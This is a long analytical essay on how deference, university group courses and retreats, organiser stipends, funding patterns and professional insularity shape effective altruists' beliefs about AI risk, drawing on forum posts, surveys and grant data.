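In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated humanity's extinction by AI as almost certain and proposed that people try to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, thought the essay had a large effect mainly because of who wrote it, since it contained few substantial arguments. His response, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel was especially worried about newcomers, who may not know how much opinions vary. He did not dismiss the danger himself, and gave a low-to-mid single-digit percentage probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century.

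Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected that by 2010 there would be nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power, and their AI then rapidly improving itself and transforming the world. AI has instead advanced with enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him.

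Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people who make no bold claims never build up a mixed record. Yudkowsky had seen early that AI could be a serious danger, and Ngo thought this mattered more than whether Yudkowsky's probabilities were too high. He thought people should defer to others mainly about which ideas to take seriously. Rewarding caution is also risky because the people with the most sensible-sounding estimates may be those who defer most, so anyone who defers to them may be relying on views they took from someone else.

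Ngo also cited the community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. That argument works only to the extent that members moved for their own reasons. If they moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, their agreement mostly repeats his opinion, and Garfinkel complained that much of the agreement came from such trust.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo that the numbers matter a great deal to anyone choosing what to fund. If the chance of extinction from AI is 99.99 percent, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50 percent, it makes a lasting difference in half of cases, so the work is worth 5,000 times as much. Shah had heard the 99.99 percent figure second-hand, and others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95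 percent. Even at 95 percent, preventing the pandemic would be worth only a tenth as much as at 50 percent.

Ngo answered that nobody should borrow a single number from someone else's worldview. A person could instead divide their money and time among plausible worldviews, and spend each share on whatever matters most according to that worldview. The share for Yudkowsky's worldview might go to training promising researchers, while the rest continued to support pandemic work. This resembles Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification, and it makes decisions less sensitive to any one person's confidence. Shah pointed out that the size of the shares still matters, since raising one from 10 to 20 percent doubles the resources in it, and the two never fully agreed.

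Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly defended its main claim, because it set out Yudkowsky's bad predictions without weighing them against his long experience and early insight. He stood by the view that pioneers are not always the best judges of their own ideas. Someone can be first to an idea because they are quick to become certain, and they may grow attached to it. People such as Karnofsky, who started out sceptical, have at least shown that they can change their minds. This seems right. A pioneer's record is a good reason to read the arguments carefully, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the risk is 5 percent or 95 percent.

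### Saying where a belief came from

To avoid double counting, Lewis suggests that people keep two figures, one for their independent impression and one for what they believe after taking everyone else into account. They should act on the second but mostly share the first. If Beatrice and Charlie had each announced 40 percent, the newcomer would have arrived at 53 percent instead of 67.

Keeping two figures also lets people explore unpopular ideas without overrating them. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own macroeconomic theories but thinks that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour. A community in which everyone defers stops finding anything out, so some members have to do original work on AI risk even if each of them would be more accurate, on average, by copying the consensus.

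Clarke recommends naming sources and offers sample sentences, such as saying that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into the bio anchors framework and haven't checked its assumptions, or that you simply defer to Cotra. In *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum discussion, one contributor gives a 50 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated in under five years, and adds that deferring to other experts wouldn't make that timeline much longer, so readers can see roughly how much of the estimate is the contributor's own.

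Both habits take little effort, but they depend on people knowing where their beliefs came from. The example of the reader who traced apparently personal opinions back to Cotra and Kokotajlo shows how hard that can be. Prestige makes it harder, because if members admire people who have their own view of AI, some will describe a borrowed view as an independent impression. Listeners will then trust it more than if the speaker had openly admitted to deferring. Writing down an estimate before asking what anyone else thinks would help, but many people are already told how worried to be when they first hear about AI risk.

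If three members each cite a different person, such as Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, they appear to have three separate sources, but all three sources may rely on the same assumption about how much computing power advanced AI needs. A listener learns more if each member also states the assumption that persuaded them, because the listener can then check it.

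## Student groups, courses and retreats

Many effective altruists first hear the case for AI risk from other students. A university group usually starts newcomers on an introductory course. Those who want more can talk one-to-one with organisers, attend a conference, go on a retreat and eventually help to run the group. Along the way they hear more arguments and spend more time with people who accept those arguments. The Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team counts the friendships students form this way as a reason to work with them, because in-person ties make people more likely to take significant action.

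Most newcomers drop out. Li and colleagues give figures for two sets of student groups that the Centre supported in 2025.

| Students in 2025 | Groups with standard support | Groups in a pilot programme |
|---|---|---|
| Came to an introductory event | about 1,500 | 638 |
| Finished the introductory course | about 700 | 235 |
| Highly engaged, by the Centre's measure | about 275 | 84 |

Together the groups had about one highly engaged member for every six people who came to an introductory event. The figures don't track individuals, and some of the highly engaged members probably joined in earlier years. The figures also don't cover what anyone believed, so they can't show whether students who cared most about malaria were more likely to leave than students who cared most about AI.

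### The introductory course

The course, which many groups call a fellowship, is about eight weekly discussions of set readings. The facilitator is often a student who took the course recently. Dave, a former president of Columbia University's group, described its version in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). The first three weeks covered how much good a person can do, the differences between charities, and concern for animals. The next three covered existential risk, longtermism and AI. In the seventh week students discussed their own views, and in the eighth they planned what to do next. Dave summed up the sixth week as "AI is going to kill us all! You should be working on this", and admitted he was exaggerating.

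The syllabus comes from a handbook the Centre publishes. Its chapter on AI, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, starts from the claim that transformative AI may well arrive this century. Its readings include *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* and an overview of experts' timelines. Students also skim advice on what they can do to help, so they learn about the danger and how to act on it in the same week. Much of the criticism is in the optional reading or comes a week later, when students reflect on their doubts.

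Longtermism takes up much of the course by design. The Centre once aimed for its content to be about 70 to 80 percent longtermist, and thought the course fit that aim. In the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, one organiser thought this was too much for beginners. This person came from vegan advocacy, took a shorter course with a single week on longtermism, and accepted the idea only after much reading and thought. More of it at the start might have scared them away. Another organiser replied that leaving the material out would be less honest, because newcomers who look at EA job listings will see the AI jobs anyway and wonder why nobody mentioned them.

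Dave thought the students who stayed were mainly those who accepted the ideas in the weeks on existential risk, longtermism and AI. Some had passionate facilitators or felt social pressure, and others were already inclined to agree. Students who liked the first three weeks but rejected the next three might mistakenly conclude that they didn't belong in EA. Trammell's model similarly describes people dropping out of a long argument, but students may also leave because they care more about a different subject.

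### A conversion at a retreat

Dave took the course in the spring of his first year and loved it. He asked the organisers how to get more involved, and within three months he was at EA Global in San Francisco. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations there and felt welcome. He then went straight to a retreat for longtermists who did community building (the organised recruitment and support of members).

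He knew little about the ideas people were discussing there and mostly nodded along. After each conversation he told himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone he spoke to thought AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety.

Most people at a retreat for longtermists would favour AI safety whether or not it was the best cause, but that is hard to remember after hearing the same conclusion from several impressive people.

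Dave also blamed the format. People in an unfamiliar place are reluctant to stand out by disagreeing with the organisers. For five days they hear confident claims about subjects they don't know, with no time to look up counterarguments, so they have to trust the speakers. Anyone who checks the claims afterwards starts out unusually confident in them. Dave decided that "I got duped" only after several months and another look at some well-known criticisms of EA.

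In the meantime, people at the retreat and at later events had responded well when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and they hadn't expected him to offer evidence. Once he had doubts, he had to explain them. This unequal scrutiny can mislead a group even if everyone in it is sincere. Two students might have equally thin reasons, one for choosing AI safety and the other for choosing global health. If only the second has to defend her choice, the group will hear about the weaknesses in her reasoning but not in his.

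As president, Dave added to the problem. In the last week of a course, he asked five students which issue was most pressing. Two said global health, two said AI safety and one said climate change. He then urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but didn't follow up with the other three. If those three had left, the group would have become keener on AI safety even if nobody had changed their mind.

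He also ran a retreat for new members from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania. It went well socially, but he convinced none of them to take EA seriously. He felt he had failed, although he knew converting people wasn't supposed to be the goal. Everyone at this retreat was new, whereas the earlier one had a crowd of confident believers, who may have mattered more than the retreat format.

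Dave acknowledged that he had written more aggressively than he first intended because he felt disillusioned and betrayed. He knew Columbia best, and the rest of his information came from organisers at other selective American universities. He suspected that he overestimated facilitators' influence, since people who become highly engaged mostly held similar views beforehand. He also accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem.

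### The people who walk away

Dave's account is about someone who joined, while *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022), published a year earlier, describes people whom student groups put off. Hawking arrived at university already knowing about EA but avoided the local group. It advertised walks with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice, which seemed too much like a student religious society. One friend raised objections in the first session of a course. The organisers thanked him but didn't answer them satisfactorily, then built on the claims he had disputed. Another friend freely called EA a cult, though as far as Hawking knew, that friend had never been to an EA event.

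Some organisers read newcomers a prepared script, or kept notes on private conversations in a contacts database without asking permission. One told Hawking that they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

Hawking imagined two students in their first session. Alice has met many people with strange, well-rehearsed arguments, and she wants time to think before she accepts another. Bob has no idea what to do with his life and would like someone to tell him, especially if a close group of friends comes with it. Organisers who measure success by the number of highly engaged members will prefer to spend their time on Bob. If it takes two hours to win over someone like Bob and ten to win over someone like Alice, an organiser with ten hours can recruit five Bobs or one Alice, and the Bobs will recruit others in the way that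 worked on them. Fast growth makes this worse, because in a movement that doubles every year, half the members have belonged for less than a year.

Hawking thought EA was losing people it needed because of this. EA's leaders had recently ranked five kinds of talent, including government expertise, management and the ability to set priorities, as scarcer than technical knowledge of AI. Hawking expected people with some of these strengths to be slower to commit. Hawking also warned against offering friendship and respect in exchange for agreement, since some students would then say AI safety was important just to belong.

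This is partly speculation. One commenter replied that it is just as easy to imagine a clever sceptic who joins EA and an aimless believer who joins some other society. Hawking gave real examples of people who stayed away, but didn't compare them with people who joined. An organiser in Cambridge had a little more evidence from a freshers' fair, where staff at a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three people calling EA a cult after visiting the EA table. These students were only 1 to 1.5 percent of those who passed, but others may have thought the same without being overheard.

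James, from the Global Challenges Project, which ran student workshops, agreed that organisers favour people who already share their views, but gave a simpler explanation. Most organisers have a few hours a week for the group alongside their studies, and people who share their views are easier to talk to. If that is the main cause, changing how groups measure success won't help much, and organisers need more time or help. James also advised organisers that it wasn't their job to make anyone an effective altruist.

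### Seeking the truth and changing the world

In a reply to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, MacAskill said that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of existential risk from AI and certain views in decision theory. His biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he might think very differently if he had been in another social environment.

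As a co-founder of the movement, MacAskill had reason to play the problem down to protect its reputation. His admission is therefore strong evidence that the pressure exists, but much weaker evidence of how much it changes people's beliefs, because he couldn't tell what he would have believed without that pressure.

He blamed the difficulty of trying to find the truth and change the world at the same time. A group that only wants to find the truth can welcome a dissenter as someone who may have spotted a mistake, but a group that also wants to change the world needs people to act. Someone who thinks the end of the world is near will see a colleague who disagrees as at best useless and at worst harmful for spreading misinformation. So the people most worried about AI have the most reason to discourage doubts about it, even if they are sincere. MacAskill thought local groups could make this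 worse, because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

MacAskill also thought that leading researchers were often less certain than "the vibe" suggested. Most people at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, were quite sceptical about existential risk from AI, and he himself thought the case for focusing on it was far from obvious. This fits AE Studio's finding that members overestimate each other's enthusiasm for AI. His main suggestion was that AI safety should have its own movement.

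### Organisers' replies

Jessica McCurdy, who led the Centre's university groups team, also replied, speaking for herself. Her team shared the worry about how student groups reason. The most common reason it turned groups down was roughly that the organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments. Interviewers tested applicants with counterarguments, but she conceded that some people got through who shouldn't have.

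She disagreed that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgement. In her view, people rarely set aside time for big questions, and at a retreat they can meet others who have changed their lives in response. Her own first retreats were intense and often made her feel she didn't belong, but she still valued them. It helped that she could go back to another community whose members would challenge the ideas.

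Another commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. Its workshops deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter had accepted the risk of this approach because the staff taught ways of thinking and, in the commenter's experience, never discussed how to apply them to AI safety, although many of the staff were convinced that existential risk mattered. The commenter became much less supportive of the university programme after learning that EA retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a cause.

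Other people's experiences varied. One former organiser told almost the same story as Dave and had left a club where nearly all the regulars focused on AI safety. A commenter recalled a student who said they "should" put longtermism or AI safety first, but named mental health when asked for their actual priority. But an organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada recognised none of Dave's complaints. Their group ran practical projects instead of introductory courses and paid nobody. One person had heard fairly sophisticated discussion in courses at Ivy League universities. Another said senior members in the San Francisco area had often pressed them to justify their concern about AI, which suggests that the uncritical approval comes more from fellow students and new organisers.

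Commenters also disputed Dave's standard for a well-founded belief. He had written that something has probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI finishes the course believing that AI safety is the most important issue. One critic asked whether students also need a background in climate science before they put climate change first. Dave would require less evidence for mainstream causes, but that means deferring to wider society, which may not have chosen its causes any more carefully. Another commenter suggested a better test, which is whether students can give their reasons in their own words.

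### How much the testimony can support

These accounts are good evidence that some students felt pressure to put AI first, but poor evidence of how many did. People with a grievance or a group to defend are the most likely to write, and much of the testimony comes from selective universities. Dave wrote that every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who already cared deeply about animals or had a strong background in biology. But the people he knew weren't typical, since fewer than half of highly engaged respondents to the 2022 survey of members gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes.

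The groups may mostly shape the priorities of students who arrive without a cause, like Bob, which would explain the exceptions Dave noticed. If a retreat could overwhelm anyone's judgement, it should have converted the animal advocates too. Alternatively, biologists may choose biosecurity because it suits their skills, and Dave may not have noticed former animal advocates who had already switched to AI.

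*My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) goes further than Dave, arguing that who joins, what incentives they face and how groups recruit increasingly explain members' agreement better than open inquiry does. Its evidence includes a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 percent of respondents called EA an ideology. Such a poll can't show which of these influences led members to agree, or whether good arguments did.

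A student group with more applicants than places could run a better test by assigning places on its course by lottery and, a year later, anonymously asking all the applicants about AI, including those who missed out and those who dropped out. If the students who got places and those who didn't were equally worried, the course probably changed little and members' concern came mostly from selection. If the students who got places were more worried, the course had an effect, though not necessarily through its arguments.

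### Paying the organisers

Dave also objected to the "outrageous amount of money" he received for running a student club. In 2022, Open Philanthropy started a programme to fund university organisers. At the time of his post, the quoted pay for full-time undergraduate organisers in the United States was $45,000 to $80,000 a year, and part-timers got a prorated amount. If full-time means 2,000 hours a year, the rate was $22.50 to $40 an hour. Someone who worked 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year would have earned about $10,000 to $18,000. One commenter's college had paid student workers $9 to $10 an hour.

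Dave said the money hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and he proposed paying only students who needed it. Another commenter was more concerned that pay might change organisers' beliefs. Organisers who expect more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general may emphasise AI safety and then, possibly without ever noticing, come to believe in it because arguing for something they doubt is uncomfortable.

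Open Philanthropy's surveys of organisers contradict Dave's impression that pay made little difference to their work. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) reports that stipends substantially increased organisers' motivation and hours on average, and that some people couldn't have organised without them. But organisers said other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments. In what it called a difficult decision, Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants at the end of 2024, mainly because of how paying organisers looked on campus.

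In a comment on Rose's announcement, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy was choosing less cost-effective grants to seem frugal. Another reader feared that unpaid organising would favour students with family money, who could afford to gain experience without pay. Nobody had tested whether the stipends influenced what organisers believed about AI, and the decision didn't depend on whether they did.

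### New readings and separate AI safety groups

After Dave's post, a member of the Centre's online courses team said it would consider adding survey results on members' priorities to the handbook, and perhaps a discussion of deference and groupthink. The team member guessed that much of the problem was how people treated each other, which new readings wouldn't fix. The Centre then made modest revisions, moving some topics between weeks, updating the AI readings and replacing some of the older critiques. People it consulted were mostly happy with the course, and their suggestions sometimes conflicted. *In Depth EA Program*, a follow-on course, spends a week on how people form beliefs and offers AI as one of several optional topics.

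The Centre still counts highly engaged members, the measure that worried Hawking. Li and colleagues say the Centre also tracks the quality of its programmes, and acknowledge that growing too fast could damage the movement's culture and reasoning.

Student groups devoted to AI safety have changed the route more than any revision of the course. They grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years, and many came out of EA groups. Columbia University Effective Altruism ran its own reading group on advanced AI and let members leave after the second week if it wasn't for them, so that those who stayed would have good discussions. The Brown AI Safety Team's *Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) describes an eight-week course of reading and discussion, offered as a first step towards a career in technical AI safety research.

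These groups now have their own support organisation, Kairos, a non-profit that started in 2024. It took over a mentoring programme that had begun in the Centre's groups team, and Open Philanthropy later handed it responsibility for funding most AI safety student groups. Kairos provides mentors and pays expenses, but offers stipends only to graduate students. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Its programme for student groups had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities. With money from Kairos, they set out to find founders for more groups, and planned to screen candidates for "mission alignment" as well as for knowledge and initiative.

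Students who join an AI safety group know what it is for, so these groups avoid a common complaint about EA groups, that they invite students to work out the best cause for themselves and then steer them towards one. But the AI safety groups' courses don't ask students to compare AI with other causes, such as malaria, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous have little reason to sign up. Agreement in these groups is therefore even weaker evidence that AI should be the top priority than agreement in EA groups is.

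Kairos has also taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops. It considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety working on it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Kairos is now more careful with personal information than the organisers Hawking met were. Its new database of participants and job applicants requires their consent, and they can see their own profiles or opt out.

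Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to start making a difference, down from one to three years when Kairos began. It attributes the faster pace mainly to a stronger sense of urgency. Some people have dropped out of university to work on AI safety. Moving quickly could be very valuable if advanced AI is close, but Dave needed several months to start questioning what he had accepted at his retreat.

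## Funding, jobs and the cost of open disagreement

A student who comes home from a retreat convinced that AI safety matters most can often find paid work on it, which makes the belief easier to act on and later harder to give up. Funders choose a cause because they think it is important, and their grants create jobs. Ambitious members study whatever those jobs require, mostly by reading people who share the funders' view. After a few years, their income, skills and friendships depend on the cause being important. This can happen even when everyone is sincere and no funder asks anyone to believe anything.

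### From grants to careers

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, began as a side project of students with links to Stanford. Alexander Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MATS a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

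MATS admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so a cohort of 100 is drawn from 1,400 to 2,500 applications. Many applicants will have studied the field in order to apply, so a funder that pays for 100 places influences what a much larger number of people read. Applicants also have a reason to sound convinced that the work matters.

Beliefs about AI also affect funding. Karnofsky's change of mind about AI helped lead to Open Philanthropy's grants in the area. Berger, who worked mostly on global health, at first doubted that AI safety was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. The letter discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025, but he says his doubts had already been weakening for several years.

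Members' priorities don't seem to have followed grants after FTX collapsed. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that between 2022 and 2024, grants fell by 13 percent for longtermist causes and by 23 percent for animal welfare. Yet AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings rose in the EA Survey over those two years. The comparison is rough, because the data omit some funders and count pandemics as a longtermist cause, and because ChatGPT gave people a new reason to think about AI. Funding might also change priorities more slowly, by affecting which careers people train for, and that could take more than two years to appear.

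### Which cause gets more money

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that global health has long received much more money than AI. Robinson was arguing that the movement is about more than AI, and so had an interest in the claim being true.

The best check is *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo for Giving What We Can that covers more than 70 organisations. Together they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The amounts below are Moore's rough percentages for each cause multiplied by these totals.

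| Money moved in 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks, including AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $350 million | $500 million |
| GiveWell, from other donors | $490 million | none |
| All other organisations | $200 million | $100 million |
| Total | about $1 billion | about $600 million |

The right-hand column also includes work on pandemics. For AI alone, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $150 million from other funders in 2025, including $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances. The 2025 total for AI is therefore about $500 million, half as much as for global health.

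Robinson was therefore right about the total. He was also right about the year before, when GiveWell directed $397 million (GiveWell, 2025), more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI. But Coefficient Giving itself gave roughly equal amounts to AI and global health in 2025.

Robinson's claim may not hold for 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI this year, and committed $352 million in August alone. The bulletin's estimates for all AI safety funders add up to almost $1.8 billion, though some grants may be counted twice. Global health funding is also growing quickly. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, expects its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion, after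 $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Once other organisations' giving is included, AI and global health could receive similar amounts this year.

Beliefs about AI have also helped to increase spending on global health. Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a one-off surge and attributes it mainly to expected growth in philanthropy, which depends partly on the AI boom. A secondary reason for spending now is that safe, advanced AI might make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less charity later.

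These totals depend on who counts as an EA funder. One commenter on *Historical EA funding data* suspected that most of the money for the kinds of charity the movement supports comes from grantmakers nobody counts. A wider count would probably strengthen Robinson's point, since careful work on global health is older than effective altruism.

### Why AI gets more attention

AI can dominate conversation on a smaller budget because AI grants create jobs that effective altruists can apply for, and the people who get them write, give talks and advise students. The largest grant Coefficient Giving had ever announced, made jointly with GiveWell, was $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The families who receive the nets don't attend EA Global or post on the EA Forum. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to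 Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Another $68 million over three years is helping Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to roughly triple its capacity.

The movement also matters much more to AI safety than to global health. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) names the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies among the large institutions that have funded global health for years. A person can spend a whole career on malaria without hearing of effective altruism. But for much of AI safety's history, there were few places outside the movement to work on AI risk.

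Recruitment into the movement depends partly on the budget for catastrophic risks. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one of Coefficient Giving's teams aims to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, and now focuses mostly on AI. The team has funded 80,000 Hours, university groups and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Robinson runs. Coefficient Giving's global health side has its own programme for careers and effective giving, whose budget Moore puts at about $10 million a year until 2026, when it rose to about $30 million. None of this requires the Centre to favour AI, but much of the work of introducing people to EA is funded by staff on the half of Coefficient Giving's budget that AI dominates.

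### A field that recruits and checks itself

The fullest academic study of these connections is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They aim to describe how this community grows and sustains itself.

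The team examined four areas, according to a project summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed's co-authors worked: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers' main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is close gives a careers adviser a reason to recommend AI safety. Someone who takes the advice may write a paper that forum readers discuss, and the discussion may influence the next forecast. A prize can then bring in outsiders to work on questions the community has chosen.

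Ahmed explained the study's origins on the podcast episode *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). It began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's fortune was flowing into an already close-knit community that was well placed to have influence. Some computer science professors used his foundation's grants to take a semester off teaching to do research. They treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what its backers hoped to achieve. Ahmed also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothes who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

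The professors' case suggests that money can make people appear to agree without changing anyone's mind. A reader who sees established academics publishing on AI safety may conclude that they independently judged the subject important, when some mainly wanted time for research.

A descriptive study can trace how influences connect, but it can't measure how many people would believe something else without them. The study also came out of a close-knit group of AI safety critics. The special issue's editors told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers, after reviewers elsewhere had often complained that such work was too negative. People worry about much the same arrangement in AI safety.

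### Shared funders, friends and workplaces

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that AI safety researchers in the San Francisco area typically have close friends, colleagues and partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. The article discloses that Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving.

METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, is the article's main example. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It started within the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's AI standards centre. His wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving when the article came out. So a few people can connect a funder, a company,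 an independent tester and a regulator.

People the reporter interviewed generally thought everyone handled these conflicts in good faith. Personal ties like these are often found in small fields, and academics also marry each other. Working with acquaintances is also efficient. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a research team, told Transformer that assessing a stranger takes far more effort than assessing someone you already know. But each such hire makes it a little more likely that colleagues have read the same things and trust the same people.

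Outside checks would make these ties less of a problem, but they seem rare. A pilot study of ten alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28 percent.

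Financial pressure can also lead people to play down AI risk. A former OpenAI employee described staff from policy, communications and legal teams checking research papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. A safety researcher may find it awkward to doubt the danger while working at a non-profit, then move to an AI company and find it awkward to publish evidence of it.

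The money is also becoming less concentrated. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy will fall from about 70 percent in 2025 to about 56 percent in 2026. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 in what had been a "one-donor field". It also finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict. Researchers evidently don't just follow grants, though AI companies also pay for interpretability work. But new funders can still depend on established donors. Lightcone Commons, which started this year, gets its initial funding from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

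### What critics describe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, existential risk researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future. They also objected to a small, unrepresentative group making decisions about risk on everyone's behalf.

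Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and her co-author had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some senior researchers had tried to stop it, she said, largely because they believed EA funders would withdraw money the field needed. Other effective altruists had read it closely, disagreed politely and helped improve it.

Those senior researchers were predicting how funders would react, and they may have been wrong. But the prediction still did harm, because it led colleagues to act as censors before any funder had expressed a view.

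*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique of more than 20,000 words, was published in January 2023. About ten effective altruists contributed to it, most of whom worked on existential risk. It argued that organisations looking for "value-aligned" people want those who accept a whole package of views, including longtermism, and not just anyone who wants to do the most good. It also distinguished shallow criticism, which uses the movement's own language to suggest technical improvements, from deep criticism, which questions the movement's foundations or leading figures. In the contributors' experience, the movement welcomed shallow criticism and resisted deep criticism.

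The authors stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and future grants. They believed that funders who promised to tolerate criticism were sincere, but doubted they would keep the promise. They thought grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, were socially close to the leading researchers, and sometimes dismissed scientific work because the people doing it weren't value-aligned enough. Readers can't check these claims because the authors couldn't give details without revealing who they were.

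Most of the group had reached their criticisms separately and learned only in private conversations that others agreed. This is a small example of the silence that can lead members to misjudge what their peers believe. The example can't show how common such silence is, because the people who wrote the post already agreed with one another.

Fear of losing a grant can silence people even when the risk is low. Suppose 20 researchers each see a 5 percent chance that a critical post would cost them their funding. Each would bear that risk alone, while any benefit from the post would go to the whole movement, so all 20 keep quiet. By their own estimate, only about one of them would have lost funding if they had all posted. Because nobody posts, they never find out whether 5 percent was too high. This fear would matter less in a field with ten equal funders, where offending one would leave 90 percent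 of the money available.

A funder could test whether critics are right to fear losing funding. It could ask outsiders to score past applications with the names removed, then check whether it had funded public critics less often than other applicants with similar scores. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Paying for criticism

The movement also rewards people for criticising it. A 2022 contest for critiques of effective altruism drew 341 entries and paid out $120,000. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of the bio anchors report, the forecast behind many members' views on when advanced AI will arrive. Another went to a critique of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model. Both were demanding pieces of work that examined a model in detail, the sort of criticism the anonymous authors thought the movement already handled well.

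Those authors pointed to a different entry, written under a pseudonym, that warned about conflicts of interest and about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, and FTX collapsed soon afterwards. Most entries won nothing, so its failure to win is weak evidence of bias, but the warning looks much more valuable now than it did to the judges.

Open Philanthropy (2023) then offered $225,000 for six essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported that the funder gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament had found superforecasters far less worried than AI experts. Schukraft, who helped to run the contest, acknowledged that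 the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder's staff and hadn't changed the judges' views much.

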